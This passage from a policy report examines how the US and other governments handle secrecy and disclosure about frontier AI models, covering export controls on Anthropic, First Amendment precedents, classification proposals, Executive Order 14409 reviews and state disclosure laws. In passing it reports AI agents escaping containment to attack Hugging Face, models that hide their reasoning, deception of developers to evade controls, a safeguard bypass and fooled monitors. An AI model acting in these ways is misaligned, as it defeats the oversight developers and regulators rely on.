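The act can therefore apply to a privately invented AI method, but only if someone tries to patent it. AI companies mostly protect their best training methods as trade secrets, so the patent office has no application to examine.

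### The export control order against Anthropic

Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, even inside the United States, where sharing controlled technology with a foreign person counts as exporting it. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, and a wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter of this kind about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards, and far fewer customers could use it.

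According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before transferring either of two AI models "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

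The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration the company reviewed, this technique had found a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official instead blamed the company's "recklessness" in addressing the weakness, which had damaged the government's trust. Lutnick's letter gave no details, so outsiders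 had little basis for judging between the two accounts.

On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5. The department lifted the restrictions on both models on June 30, after eighteen days, as Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

The legal basis was weak in places. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two grounds in the first letter: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against supplying military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick applied that rule to every foreign person.

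The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if the software is not transferred. A bill then before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

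Lutnick restricted who could use the models but did not make any research secret. Anthropic could still publish its test results, and it publicly described the alleged bypass on the day the letter arrived. Its American staff needed no clearances to keep working. Export rules generally exempt published information and basic research that scientists intend to publish, so the department could not easily have used those rules to stop a paper.

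Even so, the order interfered with outside safety checks. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but the ban now covered its foreign staff as well as Chinese spies. American researchers who studied the models as ordinary customers also lost access.

### The *Progressive* and *Bernstein* cases

Classifying a company's research would restrict speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, orders that forbid publication in advance. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

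The government did temporarily win such an order in 1979. The writer Howard Morland had worked out much of the design of the hydrogen bomb from interviews and public sources, and *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish his article. The Department of Energy argued that it was dangerous to explain certain concepts together for the first time, even if the facts behind them were public. A federal judge in Wisconsin agreed to block the article. He accepted that this restricted free speech, but thought that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war.

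About six months later, a newspaper in the same state published a letter containing much the same information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court ruled on whether the government can lawfully use the Atomic Energy Act to silence a private citizen. Quist calls the case the only time the government has gone to court against a private party who refused to keep Restricted Data secret. The lawsuit probably drew attention to the article, and it showed readers that the government took Morland's design seriously.

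In the early 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with an explanatory paper. The State Department classed such software as a munition and told him he needed a licence. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a district court ruled in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech.

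An appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the encryption licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, but it ruled narrowly and accepted that much software is not expressive. The appeals court then withdrew the opinion so a larger panel could rehear the case, which means the ruling binds no court. The government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing took place.

### Mark and Scher on classifying AI research

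Mark and Scher (2025) apply these cases to AI in *Governing AI R&D*. Mark works at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, two organizations concerned with dangerous AI. They think classification is sound policy, which makes their doubts about its legality more persuasive.

The First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because people write, read and discuss them. It probably doesn't protect model weights, because nobody uses trillions of numbers to express an idea to another person. University research gets strong protection, and company research perhaps somewhat less.

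If the government forbade a researcher to publish an algorithm, that would be what Mark and Scher call a classic prior restraint, and the government would have to prove that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. A licensing system for model releases would be easier to defend, as long as it had clear standards, quick decisions and a right of appeal to the courts, and required the government to justify each refusal.

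Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated its destructive potential. The government has more evidence now, including the attack on Hugging Face. But that attack came from a company's own badly contained agents, and it doesn't show what would happen if someone published a training method. A reader might still need a data centre and several months to build anything with the method, so the damage would rarely be immediate. Working instructions for making a virus, or for attacking a particular power station, would come closer to meeting the test.

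Mark and Scher also found no agency with the authority to classify AI research. Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court expects Congress to clearly authorize agency decisions of great economic or political importance. President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for parts of his 2023 order on AI, but Congress wrote that law to increase the supply of critical goods, and Mark and Scher consider it too risky a basis for controlling AI.

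One proposal would model a new law on the Atomic Energy Act. In that act, Congress defined a category of secret information and assigned a civilian agency to control it. Congress made declassification easier in 1954. Before then, the agency could release information only if this would not harm national security. The new standard allowed release if it posed no "undue risk", and the agency had to keep reviewing what it could release.

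This is a good precedent for how an agency could run such a system. It is a weaker guide to whether the system would survive in court, because the only real test, the *Progressive* case, involved a hydrogen bomb.

Slow rulemaking is another obstacle. Before an agency can issue an important rule, the White House may take up to 90 days to review the draft. The public then usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the final review may take another 90. These steps can take up to 240 days, not counting drafting, and open models can match a closed model's abilities in less time. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI agency from most of these steps. That would make the agency faster but also remove some of the public's few chances to object to a system of secrecy.

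### How the law would treat one discovery

Suppose a researcher at an American AI company finds a training method that needs a tenth of the usual computing power. Her team includes a permanent resident from India and a Canadian on a work visa. Another colleague, an American safety researcher, notices that models trained this way hide their reasoning more often, and he wants to publish a warning.

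If the government does nothing, the method is a trade secret. The company can share it with almost anyone, although existing export rules restrict what it can send to some countries and military users. The whole team can normally continue working. The safety researcher needs the company's permission to publish, and the company can fire and sue him if he publishes without it. Federal law protects him if he reveals the secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. This may not help him, because training a model that hides its reasoning is not necessarily illegal.

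Export controls are a poor tool for keeping research secret. If the Commerce Department sent a letter like the one to Anthropic, but covering the method, the company could still tell any American, including a competitor or a senator. The Indian colleague could stay on the project, because export rules don't treat permanent residents as foreign persons, but the Canadian would have to stop until the company got a licence. The safety researcher could probably publish the method and his warning with the company's permission, since published information is generally exempt. Until it was published, he could not explain the method to a friend in London.

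If the team had made the discovery under a classified government contract, the agency could classify it. Only people with a clearance and a need to know could then see it. Foreign citizens can't normally get clearances, so the Indian and Canadian colleagues would lose access. The company could not show the method to an outside evaluator such as METR unless the evaluator's staff had clearances. The safety researcher would have to submit his paper for review before publishing it.

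A law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act would be the most restrictive option. If a company discovered a method that met the legal definition, the method would be secret from that moment, even if the company had funded all the research. The company might not know this until it took legal advice. The researcher who discovered the method would need a clearance to keep working on it. A competitor that found the same method independently would also have to keep it secret, and the two companies could not compare safety problems without official permission.

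The safety researcher might be allowed to publish a general warning that some training methods encourage models to hide their reasoning, but other scientists could not check his claim without the method. He would have a strong First Amendment case if he sued, but parts of the evidence would probably be secret, as they were in the *Progressive* case.

### Whether classification would be worth it

Supporters of classification can fairly say that companies are bad at keeping secrets, and that a method stays secret only if every company withholds it. A law could bind every American developer at once. It would also serve Aschenbrenner's aim of keeping algorithmic secrets from China.

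Classification could increase sharing within a closed group. From 1955, the Atomic Energy Commission gave permits to private companies that wanted to use Restricted Data for civilian purposes. Cleared AI companies could likewise exchange findings about dangerous training methods that they would otherwise hide from each other.

But AI is harder to contain than nuclear weapons. A country that learned how to build a bomb still needed uranium or plutonium, and Mark and Scher accept that the physical barriers to building AI are much lower. American law also can't classify what foreign researchers discover, such as the training method that DeepSeek published before using it for R1. If secrecy about methods now delays rivals by at most one to four months, a classification law would have to delay them much longer to justify its drawbacks.

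Congress would also struggle to define what is secret. The first draft of the 1946 Atomic Energy Act would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. Quist reports that legislators found this line too hard to draw and ended up controlling nearly everything. The line is probably even harder to draw in AI, because the same training method can produce a customer service chatbot or a model that breaks into networks.

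Classification would be hard on the people who build and check the models. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022, 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degrees in China, slightly more than had earned them in the United States. Some have since become US citizens, but a clearance requirement would exclude many others, who might take their knowledge to a foreign competitor.

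Strict limits on who knows what can also cause accidents. Quist mentions an allegation that these limits nearly led to an uncontrolled nuclear reaction at one of the Manhattan Project's Oak Ridge plants. An AI company's safety staff could similarly miss a danger if they weren't allowed to know how a model was trained.

Officials might also misuse the power to classify AI research. Executive Order 13526 forbids them to classify information to hide lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition, but outsiders can't easily tell when an official has broken that rule because the evidence is in the classified document. The president also controls the classification system, so a classification law could give even more power to the small group of insiders who would already gain it from a secret AI project.

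Britain's National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to pass a company's trade secrets to a foreign power, with a maximum sentence of 14 years, but it doesn't require the government to classify the company's research. China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, explicitly covers science and technology. The Chinese government has still allowed companies such as DeepSeek to publish the methods and weights of their best models, so a broad secrecy law doesn't necessarily stop companies from publishing their research.

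The United States already punishes people who steal trade secrets for a foreign government, as in the Linwei Ding case, so a classification law would add fairly little protection against spies. It would mainly restrict people who can now choose what to reveal, including companies that want to publish their research, staff who want to warn the public, and academics who make the same discovery on their own. That restriction may be justified for a few details, such as instructions for making a virus. The case is much weaker for training methods in general, because classifying them would silence many useful critics to gain a few months' delay.

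## Telling governments in confidence

A government could have developers report privately what their new models can do, instead of forbidding them to share their discoveries. Officials would have time to repair government networks and warn hospitals or power companies without alerting rivals or criminals. This helps only if officials hear early enough, understand what they hear and can act on it.

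### The reporting duty of 2023

President Biden's AI order of October 30, 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make such reports compulsory. A company had to report to the government if it was training, or planned to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, roughly a month of computing on 100,000 of the best chips then available. It had to describe the training and its security, say who held the weights, and share the results of tests in which people tried to make the model do harm.

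Computing power is a convenient trigger because a company knows how much it will use before training starts, but it is a poor measure of danger. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that better algorithms and further training that uses little computing power can make a model more capable without taking it over the threshold. If algorithms make computing power about three times as effective each year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, a model trained just under the threshold in late 2026 would match one trained with about thirty times the threshold in 2023.

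President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule requiring quarterly reports. That left voluntary agreements. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had each agreed to give the institute now called CAISI access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier developers. Even so, the American and British institutes published joint reports in 2024 on their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

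### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

Trump nearly signed an order in May 2026 but withdrew it, saying he didn't want the government to slow innovation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, that draft gave the government 90 days with a new model, and an earlier draft would have made the review mandatory. The order he signed on June 2 makes the review voluntary and limits it to 30 days.

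The text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a process with three steps:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, by using a classified benchmark of hacking ability.
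2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The NSA is an intelligence agency that breaks into foreign networks and protects American military ones. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which the other agencies only have to consult. The order gives the main decision to an agency with great expertise in hacking and little public record of testing AI for anything else. The benchmark tests only hacking, so it would not cover a model that could coach an amateur through making a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking, though in practice the most capable models tend to be good at both.

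The order has much less on what follows a test. Officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", but the order sets no pass mark, gives no power to delay a release, and has no rule for what happens after day 30. One clause states that the section does not authorise compulsory licensing. The most practical follow-up is in a separate part of the order, which tells the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. CISA must also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. If this works, the month of access will serve the same purpose as Anthropic's Glasswing programme and reach some of the organisations that Glasswing left out.

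### How voluntary the review is

OpenAI showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6 before launching it on June 26. At the government's request, the company gave the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

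OpenAI could legally have refused, but the Commerce Department had just used export controls to make Anthropic switch off two models, and Altman would have known that. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that after this no developer could treat a request as optional. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also calls the order an involuntary preapproval system in practice.

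Courts would probably block a formal requirement for approval before release. Just Security, a law and policy journal, explains that the president can't impose one without a statute, and the order doesn't invoke one. An informal requirement is harder to challenge because there is no decision to appeal against. It also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress gives the example of a president who secretly lets the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election and keeps it from the Democrats. There is no evidence that this has happened, and the Center accepts that another administration might have restricted Anthropic's models too.

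### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework for these reviews by the beginning of August. A White House official confirmed this and announced a meeting with industry, but gave no details of the contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

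Some details have leaked. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays an Axios report, based on three unnamed sources, that the framework exempts open models, that the government examines the others in secure environments, and that a company's own staff can make only limited use of a model during the 30 days. If open models are exempt, the exemption is large, since open models such as GLM-5.3 are now good at hacking. But GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, is Chinese and unlikely to submit a model to the NSA even if the framework covers open models.

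Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted its GPT-6 Astra model and found the process "productive". Companies don't have to reveal whether they took part, according to CBS News. A developer can therefore advertise only the reviews that went well. Customers can't tell what a successful review means because they don't know the standard.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the White House in a letter to publish the framework, partly on legal grounds. Tim Harper, who works there, said people have a right to know how the government interprets the law on these questions. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right also wanted the framework published, and that the White House had left out most open-source developers when it gave a preview. Smaller competitors have to guess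 at rules the large companies know.

*The Many Open Questions*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, said on October 13 that the framework was still unpublished (Conner, 2026). Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. There has been no sign of its release since.

### Secret methods and public thresholds

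The best reason for secrecy is that the test has intelligence value. A Semafor columnist argues that the reviews mainly give the government a head start on what is coming, for both attack and defence, and that it would want to keep this private anyway. A published list of tests would show foreign intelligence services which kinds of attack worry the NSA. Developers could also train a model on the published questions, or make sure it scored just below the threshold.

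De Mooy replies that the government has long published its thresholds while keeping its methods secret. Export rules for encryption and computer hardware gave the key lengths and processing speeds at which a product needed a licence, so a company could work out its obligations. How officials assessed products stayed classified. For AI, the public rule might cover any model that can break into a defended company network without human help. The design of the test network and the required success rate could stay secret.

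A public rule of this kind would be vaguer than a key length, and a developer near the line might still have to ask, but it would be a great improvement for everyone else. De Mooy also wants a time limit on each review (with release as the default when it expires), written reasons for any restriction, and yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed and with what results. None of these would reveal to an attacker how the NSA tests a model. There is a good case for keeping the test questions secret, but little reason to hide nearly everything else in the framework.

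A test can be kept secret and still be flawed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The Federation proposes that the standard be assessed by research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have cleared staff and secure buildings and take no money from the developers. It also proposes that the Commerce Department's standards institute publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. De Mooy says roughly 100 organisations had access by August, and the criteria would matter to them and to everyone without access.

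But those centres depend on the Defense Department and other agencies for their work. They would probably be good at noticing that a benchmark was too easy, but less willing to complain if officials used the process to favour a company.

### Britain's access to American models

A second government can provide another independent check. The UK's AI Security Institute has voluntary agreements with the main American developers and usually tests their models before release. But Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1, released on September 1, 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. The institute's director told Parliament that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, and that his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

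Later that month, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An American official said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure first, and that this had been its policy with every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

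That is a reasonable concern if the delay is short. A model that can find flaws in American networks could also help someone attack them, and each additional government with access is another place from which the model could leak. But the British institute is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. If it has to wait until American officials finish, it may get the model too late for the developer to fix anything before launch.

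The administration soon changed its mind, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported on October 12. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that day that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was cautious about how long this would last, saying in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Britain has no major AI developer of its own and would have had no legal means of insisting if the White House had refused.

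### The encryption warning of December 2026

Confidential disclosure has had at least one visible result. On December 2, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office announced that AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA nevertheless told operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to newer encryption, and to remove several older methods, including some that websites commonly use.

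Anthropic had published theoretical work on a different kind of encryption a few days earlier, after sharing it with the government and outside cryptographers. According to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a US official said the NSA's warning concerned another discovery but would not name the companies behind it.

Secrecy about the details is easier to defend here than it would be for a browser flaw, because replacing encryption takes years. In June, Trump had ordered agencies to finish replacing theirs by 2035, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems. If the companies had published a practical attack, attackers could have used it for much of that time. The agencies instead told people what to do without saying why.

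The drawback of telling governments in confidence is that outsiders cannot judge how worried to be. The guidance contained no claim that anyone had broken the methods on its list. A bank deciding whether to spend heavily on new encryption next year has to trust the NSA, which also has an interest in reading other people's messages. Outside experts could debate the importance of Anthropic's paper, and some thought the company had exaggerated it, but the undisclosed discovery has had no such public scrutiny.

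### What officials need in order to act

Interpreting test results takes expertise that governments have trouble hiring. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained in June that his successors had dismissed the risks and so had not recruited the experts they now needed. PYMNTS quotes him calling the outcome an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". Khan is their political opponent, and the NSA employs excellent hackers. But the order provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the benchmark and the clearinghouse would have. Officials who can't evaluate a model themselves will have to rely on the developer's account of it.

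Officials also need to decide in advance which results call for which response. Otherwise, they have only a general unease to weigh against the developer's launch date. De Mooy suggests a short list of possible outcomes, from release without conditions to restriction under a named law. Officials also need the legal power to act. At present, an official who learns of a dangerous model can try to persuade the company, try export controls, which Congress did not design for this purpose, or do nothing. A law with clear grounds for restricting a release and a right of appeal would protect the public from dangerous releases and developers from arbitrary refusals.

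The agencies may also have to choose between using what they learn and warning people about it. The NSA reportedly exploited one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years, and told the company only after someone had stolen the agency's attack tool. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and in May criminals used the same flaw in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England. If the NSA gets a month of exclusive access to every leading model, it could learn of many such flaws at once. The clearinghouse would push it towards repairing them if the agency passes on what it finds.

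Finally, governments have to keep what they are told secret. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about many companies' models would be an attractive target. A spy who broke into those systems would not have to break into OpenAI, Anthropic and Google separately.

### Models that companies never release

The 30 days of access come before a planned release to partners, so their timing depends on when the company wants to share the model. The rule would have worked well for Mythos Preview, which some customers had within five weeks of Anthropic's own staff. A full 30-day review would have had to start within about five days of the staff getting the model. OpenAI held GPT-4 for six months, and the same rule would have let it wait until the sixth month to give access if no partner had received the model sooner.

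The period never begins for a model that stays inside the company, as Anthropic plans for Model 2. The order lets a developer ask for an assessment of a model under development, but a company with no launch planned has little reason to ask.

| Arrangement | Compulsory? | What triggers it | Models that stay internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 reporting duty | yes, until January 2025 | training above $10^{26}$ operations | covered |
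| Agreements with CAISI | no | a major new model | only if the company offers them |
| Executive Order 14409 | no | hacking ability above a secret threshold | assessment possible, but access is tied to release |
| British testing agreements | no | a model nearing deployment | only if the company offers them |

The review could even encourage companies to keep models internal for longer. If Axios's sources are right that staff can make only limited use of a model during the 30 days, a developer would want to finish its own research with the model before submitting it. Officials would then see the model only after the developer had used it to help build its successor.

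Other promises cover part of this gap. On October 9, Trump's AI task force announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models. This should include incidents inside the company, but such reports arrive after something has gone wrong. Six companies also agreed to monitor their models during training as well as deployment, under a voluntary accord signed at the White House in September, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The latest timetable, in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, calls for an external auditor by the end of December and a review by a committee of each company's board by the end of January 2027, but neither the auditor nor the committee members work for the government.

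Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, argues that voluntary reports have not been enough and that officials need to see more of how companies use their models internally. The simplest change would be to start the review when a company's own staff are about to use a model that crosses the threshold, as the SAFE AI Act would. Under that rule, officials would have heard about Mythos Preview in February and could have tested Model 2, which no customer will ever use. Developers would object that they train many experimental models and can't wait a month for each. A short notice to the government, followed by a full test only for models that staff will use widely, would address most of that objection.

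## Telling the public: laws and proposals

When a company briefs officials in confidence, everyone else depends on what the company or the government decides to announce. Since 2025, California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules that require developers of frontier models to disclose some information to the public.

### What the rules require

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later. Its final version, signed in March 2026, adopts California's thresholds but sets a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the code gives companies a recognised way to meet binding duties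 under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU Code of Practice (safety chapter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", normally those above $10^{25}$ operations |
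| What the public gets | a safety framework, and a report on each newly deployed model | much the same | summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| What only the regulator gets | summaries of risks from internal use, usually quarterly; incident reports | much the same | the full framework and model reports; incident reports |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
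| Internal models | covered by the framework and the confidential summaries | covered in the same way | a model report must describe internal use, but a purely internal model usually needs no report |
| Permitted redactions | trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security | modelled on California's | commercial secrets, and details that would weaken safeguards |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
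| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |

New York has also opened a portal where large developers must register by January 1, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has a similar law that takes effect the same day and adds independent audits.

The report California requires on a new model can be very short. It must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't have to publish benchmark scores.

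The report is due when the developer deploys the model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. Giving the model to outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it doesn't count. A company could therefore use a model like Anthropic's Model 2 for years without publishing a report on it.

The state receives a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 limits these summaries to officials with a specific need to know and exempts them from public records requests. The provision that expressly lets officials send incident reports to the state legislature does not cover the summaries. From 2027, California must publish a yearly report on incidents, containing only anonymised and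 aggregated information.

The definition of an incident is also narrow. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says that neither state's law would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face. California's SB 53 supports this reading, because most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The closest fit is a category for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. But the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count. A prosecutor could argue that the agents were in a test of hacking, not of deception. OpenAI could reasonably have replied that the attack caused nothing close to $1 billion in damage.

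The fines are also small. California's maximum fine for one violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, so companies that comply probably do so mostly to protect their reputations.

### Proposals to tell the public more

Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball made an early proposal in *Time* magazine in October 2024. Ball, then a researcher at the Mercatus Center, is much warier of regulation than Kokotajlo and had opposed California's previous AI safety bill, so it was notable that they agreed on four measures:

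- Companies would tell the public when they first see a major new capability, even in a model they are still developing.
- They would publish the goals and rules that they train their models to follow.
- They would publish their safety cases, leaving out sensitive details.
- Employees who report dangers would have legal protection.

SB 53 protects some employees, and the frameworks and summaries it requires are a weak version of a public safety case. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish the rules they train their models to follow, though neither state requires it. No law in the table requires a company to announce a new capability when it appears. Such a requirement would do the most to end secrecy about internal models.

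Kokotajlo went further in his 2025 essay on secret AGI projects, proposing that companies keep the public up to date on their internal models' benchmark scores and give thousands of outside researchers access to the models. Regular reporting would reveal a sudden jump within weeks. Companies would also find it hard to cherry-pick scores if they had to report on the same tests each time, although the tests would need replacing as models reached the top marks.

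Giving thousands of people access to the models is riskier. If each of 3,000 researchers had a one in 1,000 chance of misusing a model or losing control of their account, the chance that at least one would do so is $1 - 0.999^{3000}$, or 95%. The company could limit the damage by keeping the weights, recording what researchers do and cutting off anyone who misbehaves. Those safeguards may be enough for research on whether a model deceives its users, but only a small, vetted group should test a version that will help design a virus.

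Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the Institute for Progress, are mainly concerned with AI systems that do AI research. They want companies to publish five kinds of information:

- what drives progress in AI generally, such as how much each stage of training contributes
- how well models do particular research tasks
- how far each company has automated its own research, including how its internal models compare with its public ones
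- how companies manage the risks, and what incidents have occurred
- the rules that companies train their models to follow

They propose that Congress require companies to disclose information only about risk management, incidents and the rules for models, and let them decide what else to disclose. They argue that disclosing general facts about training would do little to change the relative positions of the United States and China, because most frontier companies in both countries probably know those facts already. They accept that a new breakthrough may need to stay secret.

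The Institute for Progress points to two bills that would cover part of this. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to explain publicly how they decide to use a model internally, send the Commerce Department confidential risk summaries, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require a report when an internal model has shown, without prompting, that it can substantially speed up AI research.

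If the rest is left to the companies, they can stop disclosing it when they choose. OpenAI (2026) has voluntarily disclosed that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI agents a day, at the prices it charges customers, and that the heaviest users, the top tenth, were using more than $7,000 worth. These figures are useful evidence of how quickly AI is entering AI research. But OpenAI promises to continue only while "balancing the need to protect security and proprietary information", so it could stop publishing them just when they become alarming.

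### Charnock's scheme applied to one model

Charnock and colleagues say developers should disclose four kinds of information about internal models: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. They would give the public summaries and give auditors and regulators the sensitive details. They leave the exact division to later work, so applying the scheme takes some judgement.

Suppose a company's staff start using a new model, Heron, on March 3. Heron writes code and produces data for the company's next training run, and it works for up to twelve hours without human direction. It takes up 65% of the computing power that the company uses to run models internally. Engineers check 40% of its changes to the training code, and another AI model checks the rest. The company doesn't plan to sell Heron.

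| Category | Public | Auditor | Regulator | Delay for the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities: test results | main scores, and the fact that Heron is much better at hacking than the company's products | full results and test conditions | full results | none |
| Capabilities: origin | Heron came from a new training run | the same, with technical documents | the same, in a private report | perhaps three months |
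| Capabilities: computing power | a rough measure of the shift to internal use | exact figures, under a confidentiality agreement | exact figures | none for the rough measure; the exact figures stay private |
| Usage | Heron writes code and training data; people check 40% of its changes to the training code | which parts of training it touches, the twelve-hour runs, and the faults that checks have found | a summary of the same details | none |
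| Safety mitigations | the company monitors Heron and has tested the monitoring | how testers fooled the monitor | the weaknesses and the plan to fix them | weaknesses stay private, at least until fixed |
| Governance | forbidden uses, and how staff can raise concerns | which staff have access | numbers and seniority of those staff | none |

The company would send its first report when staff start using Heron, since a new internal model is a significant change. It would report again after the next significant change or after 90 days, whichever came first. If nothing changed, the second report would be due by June 1 and could be brief. If in April the company let Heron change the training code without checks, it would have to report that the same month.

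Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the public would get no report about Heron. People could read the company's general safety framework, which must explain how it manages risks from internal use. State officials would get a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk.

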